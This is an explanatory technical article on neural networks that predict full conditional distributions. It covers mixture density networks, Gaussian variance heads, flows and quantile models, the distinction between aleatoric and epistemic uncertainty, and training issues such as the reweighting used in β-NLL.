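# Neural networks that predict a full conditional distribution, and how their uncertainty is used for safe decisions

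## What the network predicts, and the ideas needed to follow it

Regression is the task of predicting a number from an input, such as the price of a house from its size and address or the steering angle of a car from a camera image. A neural network does this by passing the input through layers of simple arithmetic. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients of that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. An ordinary regression network outputs one number, while a density-regression network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over the possible answers. This distribution can differ from input to input. It may be a narrow hump around a single steering angle for one photograph of a road, but wide or split into two distant humps for another.

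The full distribution matters when someone has to act on the prediction, because a wide distribution can be a reason to slow down or ask a person. Much of the research also tries to separate the width caused by randomness in the world from the width caused by gaps in what the network learned. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can do this reliably and whether safe decisions require it.

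### What squared error teaches a network

The usual training loss for regression is squared error: take the network's answer f(x), subtract the true value y, square the difference, and average over the training examples. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, worked out what a very flexible network converges to under this loss when data are unlimited. The trick is to add and subtract the conditional mean E[y | x], the average of y over all cases that share the input x, inside the square. The cross term averages to zero, and the loss falls into two pieces:

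average of (f(x) − E[y | x])² + average of Var[y | x]

The network's output appears only in the first piece, which reaches its minimum of zero when f(x) equals E[y | x] for every x, so the network learns the conditional mean. The second piece, the average variance of y around that mean, is training error that fitting cannot remove.

Ordinary regression therefore estimates a mean that varies with the input and one overall variance for the scatter around it. This argument does not assume that the scatter is Gaussian (a bell curve), so squared error cannot distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same mean and overall variance.

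The mean is a sensible answer for many problems, such as predicting a house price when the plausible prices cluster around one centre. But it can be wrong when a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road. Let y be the car's sideways position as it draws level with the obstacle, where −1 means it passes on the left, +1 means it passes on the right, and 0 means it hits the obstacle. If half the drivers in the recorded data went left and half went right, the mean of y is 0, which is a collision.

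Training pushes the network toward 0 because that answer has the lowest average squared error. An answer of 0 misses every driver by 1, for an average squared error of 1. An answer of +1 is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, for an average of 2. The answer that causes a collision therefore has half the error of a safe one, and more data or a larger network would only bring the output closer to 0. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar situation, a car ahead with both sides open, to explain why a self-driving system needs more than a mean.

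Bishop's example was a robot arm with two links. The arm can often reach a given point with its elbow up or down, and the two poses are mirror images about the line from the shoulder to the target. Averaging the two sets of joint angles straightens the elbow and puts the hand beyond the target. This failure is common in inverse problems, where one infers the settings that produced a result and several settings fit. It also occurs in physical systems that can settle into more than one stable state. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, list both among the scientific problems where the conditional mean can be a physically impossible state.

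### Conditional densities and their parameters

The network models the whole conditional density, written p(y | x). For a given input x, this is a curve over the possible values of y. The curve never drops below zero, the total area under it is 1, and the area under it over any interval is the probability that y falls in that interval. The curve's height is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. As x changes, the curve may move, widen or split into separate peaks.

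The joint density of inputs and answers is p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x), where p(x) measures how common the input x is. A density-regression network models only the conditional density, p(y | x). It will therefore return a well-formed curve even for an input unlike anything in its training data, and the form of the curve does not indicate that the input is unusual.

A network can output only a list of numbers, so the designer chooses a family of curves in advance and the network outputs the parameters that specify one of them. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, which has two parameters, the mean μ, which is its centre, and the variance σ², which is the expected squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as y. About 68% of a Gaussian's probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Valdenegro-Toro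 (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the standard layout, in which a shared trunk of layers feeds two output heads, one for μ(x) and one for σ²(x).

A single Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot describe the car, but a Gaussian mixture can. A mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussian densities, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Drawing y from it amounts to picking a component at random according to the weights, then drawing from that component. To predict a mixture of K Gaussians over one number, a network outputs a weight, a mean and a variance for each component, or 3K values in total.

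For the obstacle, give the drivers a little scatter around each path, with a variance of 0.01 and so a standard deviation of 0.1. The right conditional density is then

p(y | x) = ½ N(y; −1, 0.01) + ½ N(y; +1, 0.01)

where N(y; μ, σ²) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and variance σ². The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the component means, ½ × (−1) + ½ × (+1) = 0. Its total variance has two contributions. The Gaussians have an average variance of 0.01, and their means have a variance around 0 of ½ × (−1)² + ½ × (+1)² = 1. The sum is 1.01, almost all of it from the gap between the two paths.

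On these data, a network with only a mean head and a variance head would converge to the single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the mixture, N(y; 0, 1.01). A controller that watched the variance would have some reason for caution, but the Gaussian's density peaks at the obstacle. If every position within 0.3 of the centre means a crash, the single Gaussian assigns about 23% probability to crashing, while the mixture assigns roughly one part in a trillion. The mean and variance therefore cannot replace the full density.

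### Where the two designs came from

In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend added a second output unit to a regression network so that it predicted an input-dependent variance as well as the mean. An exponential function on that unit kept the variance positive. Because the data don't include the true variances, they trained both outputs by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the weights to make the observed values as probable as possible under the predicted Gaussians. On artificial data whose noise level changed with the input, 67.0% of the errors on 100,000 new points fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian.

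Bishop replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture and named the result a mixture density network. Jacobs and colleagues had used a formally equivalent training loss in 1991 for a set of small networks that compete to fit each example. Bishop used it to model the full conditional density. He tested the network on a curve where each input has one output, but an output can come from up to three inputs. From 1,000 points, an ordinary network with five hidden units learned to predict the output from the input very well. In the reverse direction, an ordinary network with 20 hidden units fitted poorly even after careful tuning. A mixture density network with three Gaussians recovered all three branches, and used the Gaussians' weights to fade them in and out where the number of possible answers changed. More than thirty years later, Guilhoto and colleagues still found mixture density networks rare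 in scientific work, and argued that they need far less data than the newer generative models that scientists tend to use.

Nix and Weigend also found that a large predicted error bar can be hard to interpret. They applied their network to a recorded series of laser intensities, where the known measurement noise was a rounding error of at most half a unit, yet the predicted standard deviations reached almost 7. Where the predictions were that large, most of the spread had to come from the network's poor fit. They explained that the learned error bar combines the noise in the system with the misspecification of the model, so a large value alone does not show which of the two caused it.

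### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty about y has two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is the spread in y that remains for a given x no matter how much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is the part that more data or a better model could reduce.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts guessing whether a fair coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili should give each answer a probability of 50% in both cases. Earlier tosses don't help predict the next one, so the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because looking it up in a dictionary (it means head) removes it.

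The example also shows why one predictive distribution may not be enough to tell which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Averaged over the possible biases, the second coin also has a one-half probability of heads. The only difference is that more tosses could change the forecast for the second coin. This is why most methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty compare several models instead of relying on one.

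How to classify the uncertainty about the car at the obstacle is disputed. Choi and colleagues describe it as high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, because the network has seen plenty of such scenes and drivers do both. Guilhoto and colleagues also treat multiple valid outcomes as aleatoric, and their definition explicitly includes the effect of variables that the model leaves out. But if the designer added an input, such as whether the driver means to turn right at the next junction, part of the spread would vanish, so it is unclear in what sense that part was irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is available. They conclude that extra inputs tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit.

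*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a person who knew a coin's full physical state could predict even a coin toss better than chance. Engineers had already met the problem of deciding which uncertainty is irreducible, and *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives a pragmatic rule that calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory (the paper's word for aleatoric) if not. On this view, the labels have a definite meaning only once someone has fixed the inputs and the class of models. A car on the road meets this condition well enough because its sensors are fixed, so "irreducible given these sensors" is a usable notion even if a different car could do better.

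Epistemic uncertainty causes more trouble, because researchers disagree on its exact definition even when everything else is fixed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, count seven schools of thought on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and give a small example that three of them treat differently. A learner is estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, and its data have ruled out every model except two, which put the probability at 0 and at 1. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree, so it is maximal here. Another measures it by how many models remain, so it is close to zero. A third measures it by how much training data lies near the input, which the example does not specify.

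Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error of a model that is too simple. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will keep some error however many points are added. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers call this error aleatoric, because even infinite data would not remove it, while others call it epistemic, because a better model would. The definition given above treats it as epistemic. That is more useful for a density-regression network, because its designer can change the model and calling the error irreducible would discourage doing so.

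In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) think the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many distinct quantities to be worth keeping in their present form. They propose measuring uncertainty through a decision, as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the predicted distribution. With squared error, the best action is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance, which are 0 and 1.01 in the obstacle example. With a loss that penalizes only collisions, the variance of 1.01 no longer matters, because passing on either side incurs no loss.

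A system can use the predicted distribution in three kinds of decision. It can abstain, declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a fallback rule. It can hand over control while it is running, as in the design of Choi and colleagues, where a car switches to a conservative rule-based controller when one part of the predicted variance grows too large. Or it can keep control and choose a cautious action, one whose bad outcomes are tolerable even if its average result is slightly worse. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that an agent forced to answer immediately may not need to know the source of its uncertainty. The source matters once the agent can refuse, wait or collect more information.

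## Choosing the form of the output distribution

The chosen family of distributions limits what the network can learn, because training cannot add a second peak or a heavy tail to a family that lacks one. The family also determines how easily a user can calculate the quantities needed for a decision. Safe decisions often depend on a tail probability, the chance that y exceeds some limit, or on a quantile, the value that y stays below with a stated probability such as 95%. Some families have formulas for both, while others require estimating them from many random draws.

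Researchers usually compare families of output distributions by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the density that a model assigned to the observed value, averaged over test cases. Lower is better, and the NLL can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

### One Gaussian and its heavier-tailed relatives

For a single Gaussian, the network has to predict only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The probability that y stays below a limit t is then Φ((t − μ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and the 95% quantile is μ + 1.645σ.

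A Gaussian is also the wrong choice for skewed data and for data with occasional extreme values. It gives a value more than six standard deviations from the mean a probability of about two in a billion. A miss of z standard deviations adds z²/2 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for that case, so a few large misses can dominate the average. *Agentic Distributional Regression* (Tedesco and Finazzi, 2026) uses twelve public datasets as a benchmark, including one on the area burned by forest fires, where many fires burned nothing measurable and a few burned a great deal. On that dataset, a decision tree that fits one Gaussian to each group of similar cases had an NLL of 133.95, while the eleven other methods scored between 2.53 and 5.55.

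The Laplace distribution has a location μ and a scale b, and its density is proportional to exp(−|y − μ|/b). With the same mean and variance as a Gaussian, it gives the six-standard-deviation event a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Student's t needs one more output, the degrees of freedom ν, and far from the centre its density falls as a power of the distance, in proportion to |y − μ|^−(ν+1). As ν grows, the distribution approaches a Gaussian. At ν = 2 or below the variance is infinite, so a rule that hands over control when the predicted variance passes a threshold no longer works. Simple formulas give the Laplace distribution's tail probabilities and quantiles, and standard numerical routines give those of Student's t. Both families, however, are limited to symmetric shapes with a single peak.

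Heavier tails don't always help. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network with four output distributions on two standard datasets, Boston house prices and concrete samples. The Gaussian had the best NLL on both (−0.134 on house prices and 0.134 on concrete). Student's t came close on concrete (0.139) but not on house prices (−0.056), and the Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with ν = 1, was worst on both.

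### A Gaussian mixture, step by step

In the example of the car at the obstacle, the last layer of a mixture density network with K = 2 components outputs six raw numbers, each of which can take any real value. For one photograph, they might be the scores 0.8 and 0, the means −1 and +1, and the raw scales −2.25 and −1.5.

The scores have to become weights that are positive and add up to 1. The softmax function does this by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

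α_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The means need no change. The softplus function, σ_k = log(1 + exp(s_k)), makes the raw scales positive, giving standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.20. Guilhoto and colleagues prefer softplus to Nix and Weigend's exponential because the exponential's gradients can become unstable during training. They also add a tiny constant to keep the standard deviations from reaching zero.

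Three formulas then describe the prediction:

density: p(y | x) = Σ α_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²)

mean: E[y | x] = Σ α_k μ_k

cumulative distribution: F(y | x) = Σ α_k Φ((y − μ_k)/σ_k)

The density at the left-hand path, y = −1, is about 2.75. The mean is −0.38, a position that almost no driver takes. A crash means a position within 0.3 of the centre, so its probability is F(0.3) − F(−0.3), or about 7 in 100,000, where F is the cumulative distribution function. Nearly all of this probability comes from the right-hand component, which has a wider spread. The probability of exceeding any limit t is 1 − F(t). Quantiles have no formula, but F always increases, so a program can find them by bisection. All of these calculations use the output of a single pass through the network.

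### How many components, and how many covariances

The designer has to choose K, the number of components, before training. According to *GGMPs* (Tekriwal, Risser and colleagues, 2026), if there are too few components, one Gaussian has to cover two peaks, so it becomes wide and puts probability in the gap between them. If there are too many, several components settle on the same peak, and each has less data to learn from.

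Using too many components seems to do less harm than using too few. Guilhoto and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 components on 1,000 points from a curve much like Bishop's. The test NLL improved until about K = 5 and then stayed flat. Surplus components mostly received weights near zero, though in a fit with nine components a few overlapped, which made it harder to interpret each component as a separate outcome. The released software can discard components with a weight below a threshold such as 0.01. This removes stray samples, but it's a risky default for safety work because a component with a weight of 0.005 may represent the rare accident the user most needs to see.

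Tekriwal and colleagues, whose own method uses Gaussian processes instead of neural networks, prove that a Gaussian mixture with enough components can approximate any continuous conditional density on a bounded set of inputs, provided that the outcomes don't drift off to infinity. This holds even if all the Gaussians have equal weights and share one variance. They measure the error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An error of 0.001 is small for most purposes, but it still allows a model to give zero probability to an accident that happens once in a thousand cases. Far enough out, a finite Gaussian mixture also always has Gaussian tails. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* (Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer, 2019) avoids choosing the number of components, K, by using a continuum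 of them, but it has to approximate the density with random samples instead of computing an exact sum.

The number of predicted variables, d, affects the size of the output layer more than K does. Each component needs a weight, d means and a covariance matrix. A diagonal matrix has only d variances, for a total of K(1 + 2d) network outputs, while a full matrix requires K(1 + d + d(d + 1)/2). With eight components, the totals are 328 and 1,848 for d = 20, and 1,608 and 41,208 for d = 100. Most implementations therefore use the diagonal form. This makes the variables independent within each component, so the model can represent a long, tilted cluster only by placing several Gaussians along it.

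### Bins, thresholds and quantiles

Another option is to divide the range of y into bins and have the last layer output one score per bin. TabPFN, a pre-trained network for tabular data, predicts numbers this way. Softmax turns the scores into bin probabilities, and dividing each probability by its bin's width gives a density. Running totals of the bin probabilities give the cumulative distribution, and with it tail probabilities and quantiles, all accurate to about a bin's width. The histogram can have many peaks, but it gives no probability to values beyond the outermost bins unless the designer attaches a tail there. The number of bins also grows quickly with the number of outputs. A joint histogram over three outputs, with 50 bins for each, needs 125,000 scores.

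When a decision depends on a few fixed limits, the network can output only the probabilities of those events. If these probabilities are fitted separately, they may contradict each other, for example by making "y is at most 3" more likely than "y is at most 5". *Distributional Regression for Arbitrary Response Variables Using ReLU Neural Networks* (Ren, Madrid Padilla and Madrid Padilla, 2026) prevents this by starting with a raw score for the narrowest event, adding a softplus term for each wider one, and squashing each total into the range from 0 to 1. Softplus terms are always positive, so the probabilities can only rise as the events widen. The method needs only nested events, so y may be a curve or a graph instead of a number, but it does not give a density.

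A quantile network outputs the values of y at chosen quantile levels, such as 5%, 50% and 95%. The 5% and 95% values give a 90% interval without assuming a distribution family, and extreme values have little effect on the fit. However, the network gives no density and no information about the distribution beyond its outermost levels. Tedesco and Finazzi also note that curves fitted separately can cross, and that quantiles have no standard definition when y has several dimensions.

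Quantiles can also hide a gap in the distribution unless the model predicts them at many closely spaced levels. At the obstacle, the interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile covers both paths and the obstacle between them, and its two endpoints don't show that drivers avoid the middle. The median is also unstable. It lies on the left-hand path if 51% of drivers pass on the left, but on the right-hand path if 49% do.

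### Flows and models that only produce samples

In a conditional normalizing flow, the network outputs the parameters of an invertible function f that turns a standard Gaussian variable u into y. By the change-of-variables rule, the density at y is the Gaussian density at u = f⁻¹(y), divided by the factor by which f stretches volume there. With a single output and an increasing f, the 95% quantile is f(1.645), and the probability that y is below t is Φ(f⁻¹(t)). With several outputs the density remains exact, but computing the probability of a region usually requires sampling.

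Flows have trouble representing separated peaks. A smooth invertible function can stretch a single peak but cannot split it, so some probability always remains in between. Suppose a flow has to send half of its Gaussian to each side of the obstacle, and its slope cannot exceed 100. The density between the paths is then at least 0.399/100, or about 0.004, so at least about 0.24% of the probability falls in the crash zone. The correct mixture puts almost no probability there.

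Conditional flow matching turns random noise into a sample through many small steps. The network takes x, a time between 0 and 1, and the current position, and outputs a velocity, which a program follows until time 1. Diffusion models work similarly, removing noise step by step. Both can produce outputs with a great many dimensions, such as images, which is why they dominate image generation. Guilhoto and colleagues say that each sample usually takes 20 to 100 passes through the network, which is too slow for a control loop that runs 1,500 times a second. A program can also compute a density from a flow-matching model, but it has to run the process backward, which may take hundreds of passes for each value of y.

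These models need a lot of computation to estimate the probability of a rare event. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million samples, because the event will occur in only about a hundred of them. At 20 passes per sample, that is 20 million passes, whereas a mixture needs one.

### Mixture networks against flow matching

In February 2026, Guilhoto and colleagues tested these trade-offs on four simulated scientific problems. They argue that mixtures have two advantages when data are scarce.

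A mixture can be sample-efficient because it has a fixed number of parameters. If the true density is close to such a mixture, the estimation error shrinks like n^(−1/2) with n examples, so four times the data halves it. For diffusion and flow matching, a general rate is about n^(−1/(2(d+5))), where d is the number of outputs. For a single output that is n^(−1/12), so halving the error would take about 4,000 times the data. This rate is a guarantee for badly behaved densities, and real problems can be much easier.

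Mixtures also have an advantage when the distribution has peaks with little probability between them. Flow matching learns from local directions of movement, and in an empty region these carry almost no information about how much probability belongs on each side. It may therefore learn the shape of each peak but get their relative weights wrong. In a mixture, training on one observation from a rare peak immediately increases the weight of the component that covers it.

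The first test problem was to infer x from a noisy measurement of x/2 + 0.7 sin(5x), where one measurement can fit several values of x. The second was to predict the path of a quantity that obeys dx/dt = r + x², recorded at 20 moments, from its starting point alone. The parameter r, which took one of five values, was hidden from the network, and it decides whether the path settles down or runs off. Within each problem both methods used the same network body, and every result averages 12 random initialisations. These are the test NLLs:

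| Training examples | Sine problem: mixture | Sine problem: flow matching | Hidden r: mixture | Hidden r: flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.73 | 16.71 | 87.3 | 665.9 |
| 100 | 2.48 | 5.41 | 77.4 | 146.0 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 50.6 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 3.4 | −9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −5.5 | −12.8 |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −13.9 | −14.0 |

The mixture is far ahead with 50 examples, but flow matching overtakes it at about 500 on the sine problem and about 200 on the hidden-parameter problem. The early lead is less useful than it looks, because with 50 or 100 examples on the sine problem, both networks did worse than a forecast that ignored the measurement. In that problem, x was spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, so giving every value in that range the same density would score log 3, or about 1.10. The crossover also depends on the size of the network. A smaller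 network did better on little data (1.55 for the mixture and 3.01 for flow matching with 50 examples). With it, the two methods were about level from 100 to 500 examples, and the mixture led from 1,000 onward.

A model can have a good average NLL even when it puts too much probability in the gap between the branches. On the sine problem, Guilhoto and colleagues found that flow matching still did this at 10,000 examples, where its average NLL was slightly better than the mixture's. Putting 0.24% of the probability in the gap lowers the density everywhere else by 0.24%, which raises the NLL by only about 0.0024, so a user who cares about the gap has to check it directly.

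The third problem was a particle drifting with drag toward one of three attracting bodies. The mixture had the better NLL in all three versions of the problem, by margins of 0.9 to 2.1. Each of its main components modeled the paths to one body, so plotting the component weights against the starting position showed which starting regions lead to which body. When the simulation picked the attracting body at random, the weights correctly did not depend on the starting position. A flow-matching model has no component weights, so it can't be inspected this way.

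On the fourth problem, the chaotic Lorenz system, the networks learned to predict the next small step from noisy positions, then simulated the system by feeding their own predictions back in. The distance between the simulated and true clouds of positions (their maximum mean discrepancy) was 0.0225 for squared-error training, 0.00081 for a mixture network and 0.00038 for a mixture network with a memory of earlier steps. Flow matching was not run on this problem, so the result is evidence for mixtures only over squared error. Squared error also failed on the sine and hidden-parameter problems, because it learns only the average outcome.

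Guilhoto and colleagues limit their claim to problems with at most about 20 outputs, fewer than 10,000 examples and a density that a few Gaussians describe well. They designed their simulations to have a handful of distinct outcomes, which is the best case for a mixture. They also tested only one method that produces samples without a density, and acknowledge that a fuller comparison would include normalizing flows and ensembles.

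### Faster samplers and programs written by AI agents

A sampler can produce a draw in one pass. In *Neural Generative Distributional Regression*, Chai, Fan and Gu (2026) train a network g(x, u) that turns the input x and random noise u into a draw of y. Their loss uses two draws per training example and is lower when the draws are close to the observed value and far from each other. Without the second condition, every draw would collapse to one point. They prove that two draws per example are enough for the best attainable error rate. If u is a single number, the network in effect learns the whole quantile function. The guarantee covers the average squared error of the cumulative distribution. Like the NLL, this error hardly changes when a thin bridge appears.

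Tedesco and Finazzi's benchmark includes another one-pass sampler, which smooths its draws into a density. The sampler had the best NLL on three of the twelve datasets, but the worst of all twelve methods on the two smallest, which have 107 and 103 rows. A mixture density network did well on both of these. These results fit the argument about scarce data and, unlike the four simulations, come from real tabular data.

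Tedesco and Finazzi had an AI agent choose the distribution family. For each dataset, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the training rows and a library of distributions, and had up to an hour to write a short program that maps x to a distribution, using at most 80 numerical constants. The library included Gaussian, Laplace, Student's t, skewed and log-normal families and mixtures of them. Over the twelve datasets, the agent's average rank was 2.08, ahead of the mixture density network at 3.17 and the normalizing flow at 4.08. The mixture network still performed best on the largest dataset, with 21,263 rows and 81 inputs, where a short formula may be too restrictive. On the forest fires dataset, the agent mixed a narrow Gaussian near zero with a log-normal for the larger areas and ignored every input, because none reliably improved its predictions.

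The agent's training data might have included these old public datasets, so Tedesco and Finazzi also collected page views and edits for 1,000 random Wikipedia articles from a period after the agent's training ended. The agent's programs beat a classical kernel estimator and the one-pass sampler on all five data splits, but this test did not include a mixture network.

Their simulations also show how much the wrong family can reduce accuracy. In one, the data had a single branch for small x and two for larger x. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, returned a single-distribution program for 58 of 100 samples of 250 rows each. The median distance between its predicted distribution and the true one was 0.181 for those samples and 0.103 when it chose a mixture. Opus 5.5 chose a mixture every time. But on a harder problem with two outputs, one of five Opus runs on the same data missed the structure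 entirely. Users should therefore check an agent's choice on fresh data, as they would any other choice of model.

### The options side by side

For a single output y, the main choices compare as follows:

| Form | What the last layer outputs | What formulas give | Wrong choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Mean, standard deviation | Density, tail probability, quantile | The data have several peaks, skew or extreme values |
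| Laplace or Student's t | Location, scale, and ν for Student's t | The same, though the variance of Student's t can be infinite | The data have several peaks or skew |
| Gaussian mixture | K weights, means and standard deviations | Density, mean, tail probability; quantile by a quick search | Tails are very heavy, or y has many dimensions |
| Bins | One score per bin | All of these, to within a bin's width | Values may fall outside the bins, or y has several dimensions |
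| Quantiles | Values at chosen levels | Those quantiles only | The decision needs a density or the far tail |
| Normalizing flow | Parameters of an invertible function | Density, tail probability, quantile | Peaks are far apart and the gap matters |
| Flow matching, diffusion | A velocity or a noise estimate at each step | Nothing directly; estimates come from samples | Events are rare, time is short or data are very scarce |

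## Training the network

The NLL is also the usual training loss. At each update, the optimiser lowers it slightly on a small batch of examples. Most training faults come from how strongly each example influences the weight update.

### The Gaussian loss and its gradients

A Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² has density exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²) at the observed value y. Taking minus the logarithm gives the loss for one example:

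L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π

The first term penalises wide predictions, the second penalises misses, and the third is a constant. The optimiser works from the gradients, which are the rates at which the loss changes as each output changes:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴)

The optimiser moves each output against its gradient, so the predicted mean moves toward y and the predicted variance moves toward the squared error. Over many examples with the same x, they settle at the correct values, the conditional mean and variance. The trouble therefore arises during training, before the outputs reach these values.

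### How badly fitted points lose influence

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found a very easy problem on which NLL training fails. They trained a network on points from the sine curve y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error as the loss, the network reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian NLL, it still fitted the curve poorly after 10 million updates, and changing the optimiser, the architecture or other settings did not fix this.

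Under the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the mean's gradient is the error divided by the predicted variance σ², so well-fitted points can influence training more than badly fitted ones. Suppose a badly fitted point has an error of 1 and a predicted variance of 1, while a well-fitted point has an error of 0.1 and a predicted variance of 0.01. Each variance equals the squared error, as the variance gradient requires. The mean's gradient is 1/1 = 1 at the badly fitted point and 0.1/0.01 = 10 at the well-fitted one, so the point that needs less correction has a gradient ten times as large. Under squared error (halved, to drop a factor of 2), the gradients are 1 and 0.1, so the badly fitted point has the larger gradient.

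On the sine curve, the network first found roughly the best straight line, with a variance large enough to cover its errors. These balanced above and below the line, so the fit changed little. Then the network began to fit one end of the curve, the variance there shrank, and those points gained still more weight relative to the rest. Seitzer and colleagues showed that the mean's gradient is the same as for squared error on a dataset where each point appears in proportion to 1/σ². The effective chance of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same gradients for datasets in which some target values are rare, and calls the effect "optimization laziness".

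### Reweighting the loss

The remedy proposed by Seitzer and colleagues, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A stop-gradient operation makes the program use the value of this factor but treat it as a constant when it computes gradients. Without the stop-gradient, the factor would have a gradient of its own, and at β = 1 the variance would settle at the same constant whatever the data. With it, the mean's gradient becomes

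(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β)

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL. Setting β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error, while the network still learns a variance. At β = 0.5 the error is divided by the standard deviation, so the two points above both have a gradient of 1 (1/1 and 0.1/0.1). Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. Because the reweighted loss no longer measures model quality, they advise tracking the ordinary NLL and the squared error during training.

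β-NLL with β = 0.5 statistically tied with the best method on root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) on seven of twelve standard regression datasets, compared with five for the plain NLL and all twelve for squared error. When predicting how a pushed object slides, it cut that error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. But when predicting depth from photographs, it had a worse average log-likelihood than the plain NLL, −7.50 compared with −4.52. Networks with a Student's t output usually had better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means.

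Seitzer and colleagues warn that no loss suits every task, because a large predicted variance can come from noise or, as in Nix and Weigend's laser data, from a poor fit. Giving noisy points less weight is correct, but giving less weight to points that are merely hard to fit may make the network neglect something important. In the sliding-object data, NLL training effectively dropped the examples that recorded the physical interactions. *Halo* (2026), a paper on forecasting, suggests treating the loss as a setting to tune when the right choice is unclear.

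This failure does not always appear in practice. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained large networks on molecules, face photographs and tabular data, and all their losses gave similar mean predictions. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest, before the mean had converged. Early stopping cannot explain the failure on the sine curve, where 10 million updates were not enough. Network size may be part of the reason, since larger networks did somewhat better on that curve.

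### Variances fitted to training errors

Training also makes the predicted variance too small, and reweighting does not fix this. The network learns its variance from the errors its mean makes on the training examples, which are smaller than its errors on new examples. This happens even in linear regression, where a model with 50 coefficients fitted to 100 points leaves training errors with about half the variance of the noise. A large neural network can fit every training point exactly. The error term in the variance gradient is then zero, and the remaining term, 1/(2σ²), is always positive, so the optimiser keeps shrinking the variance toward zero, faster and faster.

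*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which studies networks that infer a simulator's settings from its output, separates this fault from the one in the previous section. The networks were still overconfident when trained with β-NLL at β = 1 or with a loss that trains the mean on squared error alone. Cross-fitting trains the variance on errors from examples that the corresponding mean network was not trained on. β-NLL raised the log-likelihood by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the gain from cross-fitting.

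Jordahn and colleagues have a simpler method that uses held-out data. They train an ordinary network on squared error, freeze it, and fit small linear variance heads to its internal layers on examples kept out of training. Each head gives a Gaussian with the same mean, and the prediction is the average of these Gaussians. On one molecular energy, this gave a test NLL of −3.46 (lower is better), against −2.98 for the best network trained to predict the mean and variance together. On California house prices, β-NLL did better (0.434 against 0.519). For another energy target, 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the training set, were enough to beat the joint methods.

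In these comparisons, the variances of the jointly trained networks had already been rescaled by a single factor fitted on held-out data. Without this rescaling, their NLLs were extremely poor, although the networks often still ranked the inputs correctly from most to least uncertain. Nix and Weigend fitted the variance on held-out data in 1994, in one of several training stages.

Training the mean first may cause the network to discard information needed only to predict the variance. Jordahn and colleagues give an example in which one input sets the mean and another sets only the noise. Training on the mean alone does not push the network to keep the second input in its later layers, so they also use the earlier layers to predict the variance.

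### Penalties on the mean and the variance

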